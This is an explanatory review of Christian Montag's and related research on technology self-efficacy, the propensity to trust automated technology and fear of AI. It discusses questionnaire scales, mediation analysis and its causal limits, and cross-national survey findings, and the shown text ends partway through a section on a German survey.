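# Christian Montag's research on trust in technology, technology self-efficacy and fear of AI

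## What are technology self-efficacy, trust propensity and fear of AI, and how are they measured?

Christian Montag is a German psychologist and neuroscientist who studies how people use digital technology and how it affects them. He began researching attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) as Professor of Molecular Psychology at Ulm University. In April 2025 he moved to the University of Macau, where he is Distinguished Professor of Cognitive and Brain Sciences. People who feel competent with technology tend to accept AI more and fear it less, and in 2023 Montag and his co-authors asked whether a general readiness to trust automated technology explains this.

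Technology self-efficacy is confidence with technology, which is easy to mistake for skill. Trust propensity is a general readiness to trust machines, and can be confused with trust in one particular machine. Researchers disagree about whether fear of AI is anything more than a low opinion of it. Psychologists study all three mainly with questionnaires, so much depends on exactly what people are asked.

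### Technology self-efficacy

Technology self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can use technology effectively. It is a form of self-efficacy, which the psychologist Bandura (1982) defined in *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency* as a judgment of "how well one can execute courses of action" that a coming situation demands. Bandura distinguished this from knowing what to do. For example, someone may know every menu on their phone and still doubt that they could fix a failed ticket download just before their train leaves.

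A self-efficacy score therefore measures people's confidence in their ability to use technology rather than the ability itself. Two equally skilled people can give very different answers, and researchers cannot tell from the questionnaire whether someone's confidence is justified. To measure skill, they would have to give people tasks and score their performance.

General self-efficacy is the broader belief that one can cope with life's challenges. A typical item, quoted in the Noba textbook chapter *Self-Efficacy*, is "I can usually handle whatever comes my way." The chapter criticizes such scales for lumping together beliefs that vary from one task to another. Maddux, in *Self-Efficacy*, likewise treats self-efficacy as a set of beliefs about particular domains and circumstances, not a personality trait. People who cope calmly with illness and debt may still ask someone else to update their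 phone. Technology self-efficacy is narrower, but it still covers technologies as different as printers and chatbots.

Maddux also distinguishes self-efficacy beliefs from outcome expectancies, which matters for the link with trust. A self-efficacy belief is the belief that I can perform some behaviour, while an outcome expectancy is the belief that the behaviour will lead to some result. "I can operate this navigation app" is a belief about myself, whereas "If I follow its directions I will arrive" is largely a belief about the app. Greater confidence in the first does not logically require greater confidence in the second. A software engineer may be very confident with computers but trust them less than most people do, because she knows how they fail. If confident users do turn out to be more trusting, that finding needs an explanation.

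### Four things that people call trust

A driver named Lena has just installed a navigation app. She already leans towards trusting or distrusting it, because she has a general expectation about whether automated systems do what they should. This fairly stable tendency, which exists before any experience with the particular system, is her propensity to trust automated technology. In *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology*, Scholz, Kraus and Miller (2024) define it as a general willingness to rely on such technology and distinguish it from the trust that forms later.

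After a month, Lena believes that this particular app has good road data and doesn't send her past an advertiser's petrol station for no reason. That belief is the app's perceived trustworthiness. Mayer and colleagues defined trust in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which Scholz and colleagues call the most popular definition. By this definition, Lena trusts the app if she is willing to accept that its mistakes could harm her. Scholz and colleagues call this willingness reliance intention when it applies to a specific risky situation, such as driving to catch a flight on a foggy night. Reliance is the behaviour itself, such as taking the exit the app recommends.

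Usage is poor evidence of trust. Lena may follow an app she distrusts because she has no map, or ignore one she trusts because she already knows the way. Researchers also use the word "trust" differently. Lee and See, writing about automation in 2004, used it for the attitude itself, while Mayer and colleagues had used it for the willingness.

People can trust a technology too much or too little. Suppose the app is excellent on motorways and bad on mountain tracks. If Lena follows it everywhere, which automation researchers call misuse, she will eventually meet a washed-out road. If she then stops using the app altogether, she will sit in traffic jams that it would have steered her around. Researchers call this disuse. Calibrated trust matches what a system can do, so Lena's would be high on motorways and low on mountain tracks.

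People with a high propensity to trust can still have well-calibrated trust. Lee and See linked a high propensity to a better understanding of when automated advice deserves trust, according to *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists. But questionnaires on trust propensity or attitudes to AI don't compare a person's answers with a system's performance, so their scores cannot show whether that person's trust is calibrated.

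### Measuring the propensity to trust machines

To build their scale, Scholz and colleagues collected 52 existing trust questionnaires with 609 items in total. They concluded that many of the items did not measure trust; some asked whether people enjoy using a system. They sorted 315 usable items by content, had four experts rate them, and ended with a pool of 47 covering four facets. Three facets are beliefs that automated systems in general are competent, are benevolent, and have integrity. The fourth, trusting stance, is a tendency to choose to trust when the outcome is uncertain and to feel good about doing so. Every item came in two versions, one about automated technological systems and one about humans.

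Members of a British online panel answered in three waves in the summer of 2021. After the researchers removed careless respondents, 669 people remained, with a mean age of about 51. The facets were hard to tell apart. People who thought machines competent also tended to credit them with goodwill and integrity, and a single general factor accounted for about two thirds of what the items had in common. This justified a short scale with one total score, in versions of 14 and six items. The six-item version correlated at .92 with the general factor from the full item pool (1 would be perfect agreement). Scores were fairly stable over roughly a year. In a separate follow-up group, the 14-item version fitted the answers adequately and the six-item version fitted slightly less well.

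When asked directly, participants judged about 35% of the benevolence and integrity items unanswerable for technology. Scholz and colleagues kept such items because participants' answers to them followed the same pattern as their answers to the rest.

The propensity to trust machines and the propensity to trust people correlated at .45 after correction for measurement error, so they share about a fifth of their variance. However, Montag, Klugah-Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence are not associated*, found no such link in a small brain-imaging sample. The personality profiles overlap only in part. Agreeable and extraverted people scored higher on both propensities, but enthusiasm for technology was associated only with trust in machines, and honesty and humility only with trust in people. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the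 personality trait that covers anxiety and fearfulness had no significant relation to trust in machines, so a low propensity to trust automation does not simply reflect an anxious temperament.

Scholz and colleagues tested whether a new scale of propensity to trust technology predicts anything that older scales miss. They showed participants videos of two robots and asked how trustworthy each seemed and whether they would use it. Propensity to trust technology predicted both answers better than propensity to trust people did. Participants also imagined a game in which they could send part of £10 to a partner, who would receive triple that amount and could send some back. Across the robot ratings and the game with a robot, the new scale explained 1 to 10 percentage points of variance beyond six broad personality traits, and 1 to 8 points beyond enthusiasm for technology.

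Those gains are real but mostly modest. In the game, propensity to trust machines should have predicted generosity towards a robot better than propensity to trust people did, and propensity to trust people should have been the better predictor with a human partner. Neither happened. This may be due more to the game than to the scale, since both partners were imaginary. Still, the evidence for the scale consists largely of questionnaire answers that predict other questionnaire answers.

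### The ATAI scale

Montag and his co-authors mostly measure attitudes to AI itself with a very short scale, the Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI). *Assessing the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence*, by Sindermann, Sha, Montag and colleagues, presents the scale in German, Chinese and English. The team wrote the items after a German media debate about jobs and the future of humankind. Respondents rate five statements from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 10 ("strongly agree"). Two statements make up the acceptance subscale and three the fear subscale. The right-hand column below shows an invented respondent's answers.

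| Statement | Subscale | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| I fear artificial intelligence. | Fear | 7 |
| I trust artificial intelligence. | Acceptance | 8 |
| Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind. | Fear | 5 |
| Artificial intelligence will benefit humankind. | Acceptance | 9 |
| Artificial intelligence will cause many job losses. | Fear | 9 |

The respondent's acceptance score is the average of 8 and 9, which is 8.5. The fear score is the average of 7, 5 and 9, which is 7. Both are well above the averages of the original German sample, 4.8 for acceptance and 4.6 for fear. These answers are consistent, because a person can expect AI both to cure diseases and to eliminate office jobs.

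Sindermann and colleagues tested the scale on 461 people in Germany, 413 in China and 84 in the United Kingdom, most of them students. Statistical analysis separated the items into the two subscales in all three groups, though the two-part model fitted the Chinese answers badly. The item on job losses correlated weakly with the other fear items, above all in China. It makes up a third of the fear score, although people can expect layoffs without being afraid of AI, particularly if they study at a technical university.

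The acceptance and fear scales had middling reliability. Reliability is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, which in practice runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when answers to a scale's items are more strongly correlated. Researchers often want at least .70. Acceptance reached .65 in Germany, .73 in China and .64 in the UK, while fear reached .66, .61 and .65. Montag and colleagues later obtained .76 for acceptance and .65 for fear in their brain-imaging sample. Such values mean that the scores contain noise, which tends to make links with other variables look weaker than they are.

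To test whether the scale measures what it should, Sindermann and colleagues compared its scores with people's willingness to use self-driving cars, the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, and two humanoid robots. Acceptance of AI correlated with willingness at .31 to .47 across the German and Chinese samples. Fear of AI correlated negatively with willingness, as expected, but only weakly, at −.10 to −.25.

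The item "I trust artificial intelligence" makes up half of the acceptance subscale, which matters for the 2023 question. If acceptance correlates with a propensity to trust automated technology, some of that link will come from the shared content. Sindermann and colleagues had also asked how much people trusted each product, but they left those answers out of the validation because the repeated word "trust" could inflate the correlations. The fear subscale doesn't have this problem, so a link between propensity to trust and fear is cleaner evidence.

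### One attitude or two?

In *Attitudes Towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) object to scales that score acceptance and fear separately. They argue that the two "merely cover different poles of the same spectrum" and that splitting them makes results harder to interpret. (They attribute these subscale names to the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, or GAAIS, but the names belong to the ATAI.) They add that the five-item ATAI is not reliable enough. Their alternative has twelve items, half favourable to AI and half unfavourable, which yield one score. Its alpha was .93 among 490 Americans.

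The complaint about the ATAI's reliability is fair, but much of the gap comes from the scale's short length. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes when a scale gains items of the same quality. Lengthening the German acceptance scale from two items to twelve would raise its reliability from .65 to 6 × .65 / (1 + 5 × .65), or about .92. The ATAI is less precise than a longer scale would be, but it takes under a minute to complete.

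It is harder to settle whether there is one spectrum. On a single scale, the table respondent's three fear answers would be reversed to 3, 5 and 1, and the average of all five answers would be 5.2. Someone who had no opinion and ticked 5 throughout would score almost the same. A single score therefore doesn't separate ambivalent respondents from those with no opinion, and Schepman and Rodway (2026), in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, think a general attitude scale should capture ambivalence.

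The statistical evidence is mixed on whether positive and negative attitudes to AI are separate constructs. Krägeloh, Melekhov and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)*, cut 96 candidate items down to two eight-item subscales and concluded that the two attitudes are distinct. Stein and colleagues found that a one-factor model fitted their data well only once they added a second factor for the negatively worded items, which accounted for 21% of the items' shared variance. They attributed this second factor to phrasing, since people respond somewhat differently to negative statements whatever the subject. Results from the ATAI cannot rule out this explanation, because both of its acceptance items are favourable to AI and all three fear items are unfavourable, so phrasing and content always change together. *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version of the Attitudes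 Toward Large Language Models Scale* found the same two factors among 576 Chinese users, using two acceptance items and three fear items about chatbots' underlying models, but this does little to settle the question for the same reason.

Montag and Ali (2025), in *Can We Assess Attitudes Toward AI with Single Items?*, report more direct numbers. They gave the ATAI, the GAAIS and two single questions, one on positive and one on negative attitudes, to German-speaking samples of 151 and 386 people. In the larger sample, ATAI acceptance and fear correlated at −.57 among people who knew ChatGPT and −.62 among those who did not. These are strong negative correlations, and the true ones are probably stronger because the scales are short and noisy. This supports Stein's side more than the two-subscale design suggests. Some people could still score high on both, though, and reporting two scores takes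 a researcher no extra work.

The single positive question worked well as a short measure, correlating with ATAI acceptance at about .8 in both groups. All the measures were related to trust in ChatGPT. ATAI acceptance was the best predictor in the smaller sample, but this is less impressive because the subscale contains the word "trust". The negative question was less specific. Among people who knew ChatGPT, it correlated at .63 with ATAI fear and at −.70 with ATAI acceptance, so a survey with room for only one negative question will measure low acceptance at least as much as fear.

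## Does trust in automated technology explain why confident technology users fear AI less?

Montag, Kraus and colleagues (2023) reported in *The propensity to trust in (automated) technology mediates the links between technology self-efficacy...* that trust accounts for confident technology users' lower fear of AI, at least statistically. In their data, the propensity to trust automated technology mediates the links between technology self-efficacy and both acceptance and fear of AI. People who feel competent with technology also tend to trust automated systems in general, and people with more of this trust tend to accept AI more and fear it less.

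Mediation analysis cannot establish causal order when all the answers come from one survey. Confidence with technology may make people more trusting, and that trust may reduce their fear of AI. If so, an evening class in computing could make people less afraid of AI. But perhaps trusting people try more gadgets and become confident that way, in which case the class might not change their fear.

### How mediation works

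Suppose a survey produces the following invented results. The numbers are standardized, so a path of .50 means that people one standard deviation higher on the first variable average half a standard deviation higher on the second.

- Self-efficacy to trust: .50
- Trust to acceptance, among people with equal self-efficacy: .40
- Self-efficacy to acceptance, among people with equal trust (the direct path): .05

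Someone one standard deviation more confident than average is half a standard deviation more trusting, and that extra trust is associated with .50 × .40 = .20 standard deviations more acceptance, which is the indirect effect. Adding the direct path gives a total of .25, so the indirect effect through trust accounts for 80% of the link between confidence and acceptance. The calculation for fear is the same, except that the effect is negative. If the path from trust to fear were −.30, the indirect effect would be .50 × −.30 = −.15.

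To test whether chance could have produced the indirect effect, researchers usually draw thousands of new samples from their own respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recompute the product each time. If the middle 95% of the results excludes zero, they call the indirect effect significant. This test accounts for sampling noise but doesn't show which variable comes first.

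The percentage is sensitive to how well the questionnaire measures the mediator. In the example, trust and acceptance correlate at .425, slightly above the .40 path, because trusting people are also more confident and confidence adds a little of its own. Suppose the same people answered a noisier trust scale, which shrank trust's correlations by a fifth, to .40 with confidence and .34 with acceptance. The indirect effect would fall to .11 and the direct path would rise to .14, so trust would appear to account for 46% of the link instead of 80%.

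### Running the chain backwards

The three correlations in the example are .50 between self-efficacy and trust, .425 between trust and acceptance, and .25 between self-efficacy and acceptance. These correlations are also consistent with the reverse order, in which people first come to accept AI, this makes them trust automation more in general, and trusting people then become confident users.

In the reversed chain, the path from acceptance to trust is .425. The path from trust to self-efficacy, with acceptance held constant, is (.50 − .425 × .25) / (1 − .425²), or about .48. Their product is an indirect effect of about .20, again out of a total of .25. The reversed chain does as well as the original, and a larger sample would not help tell the two apart.

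Trust could also come first and influence both confidence and acceptance of AI, a third arrangement that fits just as well. Trusting people might try more technology and so gain confidence, and might separately think well of AI. In all three arrangements, confidence and acceptance should be nearly unrelated among equally trusting people, which is what the small direct path shows.

The correlations rule out self-efficacy as the main link between trust and acceptance, because the indirect effect through it would be only .50 × .05 = .025 out of a total of .425. A result like this is evidence that trust lies between the other two in some sense, but it is not evidence about the direction of influence.

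The order that Montag and colleagues chose, from confidence to trust to fear of AI, has to rest on theory, and there is a reasonable case for it. People who believe they can step in when a machine fails have less to lose by relying on one, so confidence could make them more trusting. The second step, from trust to fear of AI, is easier to defend. A propensity to trust automation covers satnavs, autopilots and ticket machines, and most adults had some view of these before they had one about AI, so it's natural for the general attitude to shape the more specific one.

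The first step, from self-efficacy to trust, is less certain. A propensity to trust is by definition fairly stable, so people may well have had it before they became confident with today's devices. Those who think self-efficacy comes first can answer that it also changes slowly and that it influences trust over many years. One survey can't show which view is right.

Other studies arrange similar variables differently. *Beyond the machine* treats trust in AI as the outcome, with self-efficacy and perceived threat among the predictors. *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, by Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, also treats trust as the outcome, with positive attitudes to AI as one of the predictors. Neither model directly contradicts the 2023 paper, because trust in AI is more specific than a propensity to trust automation. Someone may distrust AI because they fear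 it, but may already have been wary of machines in general.

*The influence of college students' AI literacy on perceived usefulness* treats trust as a moderator, which changes the strength of a link, rather than a mediator, which explains it. The idea is that worries about AI lower a trusting student's opinion of its usefulness less than a distrustful student's. *Attitudes Towards AI: The Interplay of Self-Efficacy, Well-Being, and Competency* (2025), by Naiseh, Babiker and colleagues including Montag, uses AI competency as the mediator.

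### A Turkish study with another order

For *Psychometric validation of the Turkish Brief General AI Self-Efficacy Scale*, Çelik Demirci, Besalti and Kul (2026) surveyed 941 trainee teachers at seven Turkish universities in late 2024. They measured confidence in using AI, which is narrower than technology self-efficacy, along with anxiety about AI and acceptance of generative tools such as ChatGPT. In their model, self-efficacy mediates the effect of anxiety on acceptance. They based this order partly on a theory of stress in which people first judge whether something threatens them and then whether they can cope with it.

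The path from anxiety to self-efficacy was −.45, and the path from self-efficacy to acceptance was .47. The indirect effect was therefore −.21 (95% interval −.31 to −.18), or 38% of the total link of −.55 between anxiety and acceptance. The direct path of −.34 made up the rest.

Çelik Demirci and colleagues published the three correlations behind this model: −.45 between anxiety and self-efficacy, .62 between self-efficacy and acceptance, and −.55 between anxiety and acceptance. These are enough to calculate results for all six possible orders of the three variables. The first row below is the published result, and the others are calculated.

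| Order | Total link | Indirect effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety → self-efficacy → acceptance | −.55 | −.21 | 38% |
| Acceptance → self-efficacy → anxiety | −.55 | −.11 | 20% |
| Self-efficacy → anxiety → acceptance | .62 | .15 | 25% |
| Acceptance → anxiety → self-efficacy | .62 | .09 | 14% |
| Self-efficacy → acceptance → anxiety | −.45 | −.27 | 61% |
| Anxiety → acceptance → self-efficacy | −.45 | −.29 | 65% |

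Every order of the three variables gives an indirect effect, and the indirect share of the total effect is largest in the two orders with acceptance in the middle. This isn't a reason to prefer those orders, because the two strongest of the three correlations involve acceptance, and a variable like that will look like a good mediator whatever the true causal order is.

The researchers say that a survey conducted at a single point in time cannot establish causation, and they call for longitudinal studies and experiments. Elsewhere they are less careful and make the causal claim that anxiety reduces acceptance by lowering self-efficacy.

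They also ran a second model that corrects for measurement error, and based on it they suggest that self-efficacy may account for nearly the whole link. In that model, the direct path from anxiety to acceptance was −.10 and not significant (p = .845). These figures imply a standard error of about .5, so the direct path could be strongly negative, zero or strongly positive. The model therefore gives almost no information about whether self-efficacy accounts for the whole link.

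Another problem is that the researchers left out all 65 people who claimed in-depth knowledge of AI, because so many had given extreme answers. Of them, 63% chose the highest answer to every self-efficacy item, and 62% chose the lowest answer to every anxiety item. Some had probably clicked down one column without reading, but others may have been very confident and not at all anxious, the kind of people the theory is about. The mediated share was 40% with them included, so leaving them out made little difference to that figure. A more worrying problem is that some self-efficacy items related weakly or even negatively to the rest of the scale among people with little AI knowledge, who made up 700 of the remaining 876.

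### Experience as a common cause

Perhaps neither confidence nor trust influences attitudes to AI. Using a lot of technology without serious problems could instead make someone more confident, more trusting and less afraid. Uğur and Dursun (2025) concluded that AI anxiety depends more on psychological dispositions and experience with technology than on demographic characteristics, which makes experience a plausible common cause.

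Suppose, again with invented numbers, that experience correlates at .70 with self-efficacy, .70 with trust and .60 with acceptance, and that nothing else connects the three. Self-efficacy and trust will correlate at .70 × .70 = .49, and each will correlate with acceptance at .70 × .60 = .42. A researcher who did not measure experience would find an indirect effect through trust of .14, a third of the total, even though making people more trusting would have no effect on their acceptance of AI.

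The usual way to deal with a common cause is to measure it and hold it constant. In the Turkish survey, people who rated their AI knowledge higher were more confident, less anxious and more accepting, but the researchers left knowledge out of the mediation model. Adding it, using their published correlations, lowers the share that runs through self-efficacy only from 38% to about 35%. AI knowledge therefore does not seem to produce the result. This check is weak, because people rated their own knowledge on a scale of four broad levels and the analysis included no one at the top level.

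In the same survey, people's level of computer use predicted neither their anxiety about AI nor their acceptance of it once the researchers took AI knowledge into account. General experience with computers may therefore do little to change how people feel about AI. This fits slightly awkwardly with a theory that starts from confidence in technology generally, although computer use and confidence are different things.

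### When the mediator and the outcome share a word

One of the two ATAI acceptance items is about trusting AI, so researchers who predict acceptance from people's propensity to trust automated technology are partly using one measure of trust to predict another.

Suppose, as a last invented example, that the propensity to trust correlates at .50 with the trust item and at .20 with the other acceptance item, on whether AI will benefit humankind, and that the two items correlate at .50 with each other. The propensity will then correlate at about .40 with the average of the two items, twice its correlation with the item that doesn't mention trust. An analyst could therefore find a sizable indirect effect on "acceptance" mostly because the word "trust" appears in both the propensity measure and one of the acceptance items.

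The trust item arguably belongs in the scale, because trusting AI is part of accepting it. But including it makes the finding less interesting, since it is unsurprising that people who trust machines in general tend to trust AI. Researchers could check whether the result depends on this item by running the model on the benefit item alone, though a single question is a noisy measure.

An indirect effect on fear is better evidence, though there is still some overlap between the measures of trust and fear. Some scales of trust propensity, including Scholz and colleagues', include items on whether automated systems are benevolent, and a person who believes that AI will destroy humankind could hardly agree if they were thinking of AI. But a person can expect layoffs and still think that machines work well and are benevolent.

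The Turkish scales have a similar problem. One self-efficacy item is about handling whatever comes "with the support of AI", which people will endorse only if they think AI is somewhat useful. One acceptance item is about whether generative AI is easy to learn, which is close to self-efficacy. This overlap explains part of the .62 correlation between the two scales, and the path from self-efficacy to acceptance depends on that correlation.

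### Raising confidence to see what happens

A more direct way to learn whether confidence changes attitudes is to raise people's confidence. Hampel, Sassenberg and colleagues (2023) did this with blue-collar workers in *Enactive mastery experience improves attitudes towards digital technology via self-efficacy*. Enactive mastery experience is Bandura's term for succeeding at something oneself, while vicarious experience means watching someone else succeed. The researchers compared workers who practised using a new technology themselves with workers who had only a vicarious experience of it.

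Hands-on practice made workers more enthusiastic about technology, less resistant to change and less worried about losing their jobs to technology. Increased self-efficacy accounted for the first two improvements but not the third, perhaps because people can become confident operating a machine without learning anything about their employer's plans. This is relevant to fear of AI because one of the three ATAI fear items is about job losses.

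The order of events is clearer here than in a survey because the practice came before the attitudes that the researchers compared. Hampel and colleagues also pre-registered the study, recording their plan in advance so that they could not later choose the analysis with the best result. But it was a quasi-experiment, meaning that they compared treatments without assigning people to them purely at random. The groups may therefore have differed from the start, which pre-registration does not correct.

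Even with perfect random assignment, the evidence that self-efficacy explains the training's effect on attitudes would be weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Besides gaining confidence through practice, workers may discover that the technology is useful or that it breaks down less often than they feared. If those discoveries improve attitudes and are correlated with confidence, researchers will wrongly attribute their effect to self-efficacy.

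The experiment supports the idea that confidence can improve attitudes to technology, but it leaves open Montag and colleagues' question of whether general trust in automation explains the effect. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to hands-on practice, measure their propensity to trust automated technology some weeks later, and measure their fear of AI after that. A second experiment would need to change trust without changing confidence, for example by letting people watch automated systems perform well or badly without operating them. If practice raised trust in the first experiment and greater trust reduced fear in the second, there would be evidence for both steps of the causal explanation.

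## Does the pattern hold in other countries, with other measures, and for trust in people?

Some people trust nearly everyone, and they may extend this trust to machines. If so, the propensity to trust automated technology would be part of a wider tendency to trust, and Montag's 2023 explanation for why confident users fear AI less would be as much about trust in people as trust in technology.

### Trust in people and trust in AI

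Montag and colleagues looked for such a tendency in their brain-imaging study of 90 men in China, whose average age was about 23. The men answered eight questions about trusting other people, taken from a standard personality questionnaire. They also rated the ATAI statement "I trust artificial intelligence" and said how much they trusted eight products, including a self-driving car, Siri and four humanlike robots. Those who trusted AI in general tended to trust the products too, but both kinds of trust were almost uncorrelated with trust in people.

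The researchers also used brain scans to measure the density of the men's grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies. They used a statistical method to identify four patterns, each a set of regions whose density varies together from person to person. Men who trusted people more tended to have lower density in one pattern, which covers parts of the thalamus, the striatum and the right frontal lobe. This correlation accounted for about 6% of the variance. No pattern correlated significantly with trust in AI.

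The brain result is weak evidence. The researchers ran 20 tests, comparing four patterns with five questionnaire scores, and found one result below p = .05, which is the average number expected by chance alone. An earlier American study by Haas and colleagues, which used the same questions about trust in people, found that people who trusted others more had more grey matter, but in different regions from those in Montag's study. Montag and colleagues suggest that years of social life may shape the brain in a way that brief experience with AI has not, but they call this highly speculative and ask for replications.

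The questionnaire result is more informative, although the sample was small (90 people), all male and similar in age. With a sample of this size, a correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −.21 to .21. A link as strong as the one Scholz and colleagues found between the tendency to trust machines and the tendency to trust people is therefore unlikely in this group, but the study could easily have missed a weak one.

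Montag, Becker and Li (2024), in *On trust in humans and trust in artificial intelligence*, found such a weak link in much larger samples. It was small among 954 people in Germany and moderate among 535 in Singapore. They put the shared variance at about 4% to 10%, which corresponds to correlations of about .2 to .3. This conflicts more with the words "not associated" in the brain-imaging paper's title than with its data, because a study of 90 people would miss a true correlation of .2 about half the time.

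The link between trust in AI and trust in people may also hold in China. Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, surveyed 289 Chinese and 288 American adults. Trust in AI correlated positively with trust in every group of people they asked about, at .15 or more. On average, participants trusted AI less than their family and close friends but more than strangers. Some of the correlation may reflect answering habits, since participants rated AI and other people on the same five-point scale and some people prefer high numbers whatever the question. According to the review *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology*, Kraus and colleagues found that people who trusted others more also trusted automated driving more, and interpreted this as a sign of a common factor.

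Zhang and colleagues also concluded that Americans treat AI largely as a tool, because a general propensity to trust played a part in their trust in people but not in AI. This conclusion is hard to accept because the four-item scale measuring that propensity was very unreliable in the American sample (alpha = .26).

Comparisons between countries show the opposite pattern. *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) matched two international surveys across 38 countries and found a correlation of −.35 between trust in people and trust in AI. In countries where people trust each other less, they tend to trust AI more. The proposed explanation is that AI substitutes for people and institutions that seem untrustworthy. The correlation between country averages can be negative even if, within every country, people who trust others more also trust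 AI more.

Trust in people is therefore unlikely to explain the 2023 result. If confident technology users were also more trusting of other people, with a correlation of .3, and trust in people was linked to acceptance of AI at .3, the indirect effect would be only .3 × .3 = .09. Most of what the propensity to trust automated technology contributes is specific to machines.

### Confidence in the UK, the Gulf and twelve countries

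In late 2023, Naiseh, Montag and colleagues surveyed 281 people in the UK and 281 Arabs, mainly from the Gulf states. They measured self-efficacy with one question about how confident people were that they could deal with most of the challenges of everyday life. This is general self-efficacy, although the paper's introduction is largely about confidence with technology. They also used one question each to measure positive attitudes to AI, negative attitudes to AI, and the mediator, which was participants' rating of their own AI competency.

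| Sample and attitude | Total link with self-efficacy | Indirect effect through competency | Direct path | Indirect share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, positive | .195 | .089 | .106 | 46% |
| UK, negative | −.196 | −.077 | −.118 | 39% |
| Arab, positive | .217 | .079 | .138 | 36% |
| Arab, negative | −.200 | −.067 | −.133 | 34% |

The two samples gave nearly the same results. The direct paths of .106 and .138 are hardly different, but the researchers describe the first row as full mediation, because its direct path just missed significance (p = .060), and the others as partial mediation. These labels make the samples sound less alike than they are. The rows for negative attitudes add little information, since people's positive and negative answers correlated at −.87 in the UK and −.74 in the Arab sample.

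Participants rated their own competency, so the mediator measures confidence with AI. The finding is therefore that people who feel able to cope with life also tend to feel able to use AI, and people who feel able to use AI tend to like it. Competency correlated with positive attitudes at .38 in the UK and .33 in the Arab sample, compared with .21 and .22 for general self-efficacy. Confidence with AI, the narrower measure, was thus the better predictor, which fits the 2023 study's choice of technology self-efficacy. Naiseh and colleagues did not measure trust, so their results cannot show whether it accounts for the link.

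Arab participants were clearly more positive about AI, averaging 3.88 against 3.17 in the UK. The paper also reports higher self-efficacy in the UK, but this is probably a mistake, because it gives averages of 3.67 for British men and 3.45 for British women, against 4.41 and 4.29 for Arab men and women. If self-efficacy was higher in the Arab sample, it could account for perhaps a quarter of the gap in attitudes, judging by how strongly the two were linked within each sample. Education may also have contributed, since 82% of the Arab participants had a university degree or were studying for one, compared with 54% of the British.

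Cvetkovic and colleagues surveyed 11,259 users of AI and other smart technology in twelve countries. Five questions measured people's confidence that they could learn to use new AI tools, and one asked how much they trusted AI in general. Confidence significantly predicted trust in nine countries: Australia, Brazil, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Portugal, South Africa and the United States. It did not in Finland, Ireland or Japan.

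The pattern is more consistent than this suggests, because the coefficient was positive in all twelve countries. Ireland's coefficient of .10 was not significant among 340 people, while Portugal's smaller coefficient of .07 was significant among 1,312, so these results don't show that confidence matters in Portugal but not in Ireland. However, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the highest coefficient, Brazil's .20, and the lowest, Japan's .05, since each country had more than a thousand participants.

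All these coefficients are also smaller than a simpler analysis would give, because Cvetkovic and colleagues compared people with equally positive attitudes to AI. If confidence makes people like AI and liking AI makes them trust it, this comparison removes that part of the effect. Positive attitudes strongly predicted trust everywhere. So did relatedness, the feeling that new technology brings one closer to other people, with coefficients from .19 to .40. A confident user who feels isolated by technology may therefore trust AI less than a hesitant user who feels that technology brings her closer to her family.

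Users' confidence predicted trust in the companies that develop AI in only three countries and did not predict trust in social media giants in any country, so confident users were not simply more trusting in general.

### Trust propensity and ChatGPT

Two Swiss studies measured the propensity to trust alongside trust in a particular AI system. Karg, Ritz and Asprion (2025), in *Propensity Matters*, questioned 105 people who had used ChatGPT, all but one of them students. They asked how respondents perceived its performance (whether it is reliable and competent), its process (whether they can understand and predict it) and its purpose (whether its developers mean well). In their first model, these perceptions and the propensity to trust each predicted trust in ChatGPT, which predicted the intention to use it.

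That model fitted the answers badly. The researchers then added a path from propensity to each of the three perceptions, choosing at each step a plausible path that greatly improved the fit. The new model fitted almost perfectly, which is not surprising because they had adjusted it to the same 105 people they tested it on. It still had to be tested on a new sample. Karg, Jäger and Asprion (2026), in *Trust in AI Revisited*, put the same questions to 97 employees of a major Swiss bank.

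| Path | Students | Bank employees |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity → trust in ChatGPT | .258 | .340 |
| Performance → trust | .377 | .224 (not significant) |
| Process → trust | .132 (not significant) | .011 (not significant) |
| Purpose → trust | .206 | .298 |
| Propensity → performance | .550 | .558 |
| Propensity → process | .375 | .332 |
| Propensity → purpose | .253 | .349 |
| Trust → intention to use | .328 | .397 |

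The data supported all three added paths. People with a high propensity to trust rated ChatGPT's performance more highly, found it easier to understand and credited its developers with better intentions. Together, the direct path and the three indirect ones give a total link of .57 between propensity to trust and trust in ChatGPT, both among the students and among the bank employees. Such close agreement is partly luck in samples this small, but it is still the most consistent result in the two papers.

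Karg and colleagues point out that performance no longer predicted trust among the bank employees. They suggest that the employees, who did not use ChatGPT at work, had seen too little of it to judge. That may be so, but the two groups may not actually differ, because the 95% interval for the bank employees' path runs from −.03 to .48, which includes the students' figure of .377. The model as a whole also fitted the new sample less well than researchers usually require.

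These studies support one step in the 2023 explanation, from a general propensity to trust to an attitude towards a specific AI. They don't test the step from self-efficacy to propensity, because neither measured self-efficacy, and neither asked about fear. Because both were one-time surveys, the influence could also run the other way, since a good year with ChatGPT might raise someone's opinion of automated systems in general. Trust explained only 11% of the variance in the students' intention to use ChatGPT and 16% in the bank employees', so many people intend to use a system they don't particularly trust.

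### People who know more and worry more

A German survey seems to contradict the idea that competent people fear AI less. TU Darmstadt and the polling institute YouGov questioned a representative sample of more than 2,000 people. According to the university's *Those who understand AI better are more afraid of losing their jobs* (2026), people who understood AI better worried more about their jobs, and about 43% of those with very good knowledge of AI expect that it could soon take over their work. Peter Buxmann, who led the project, concludes that those who understand AI best are also the most aware of how disruptive it could be.

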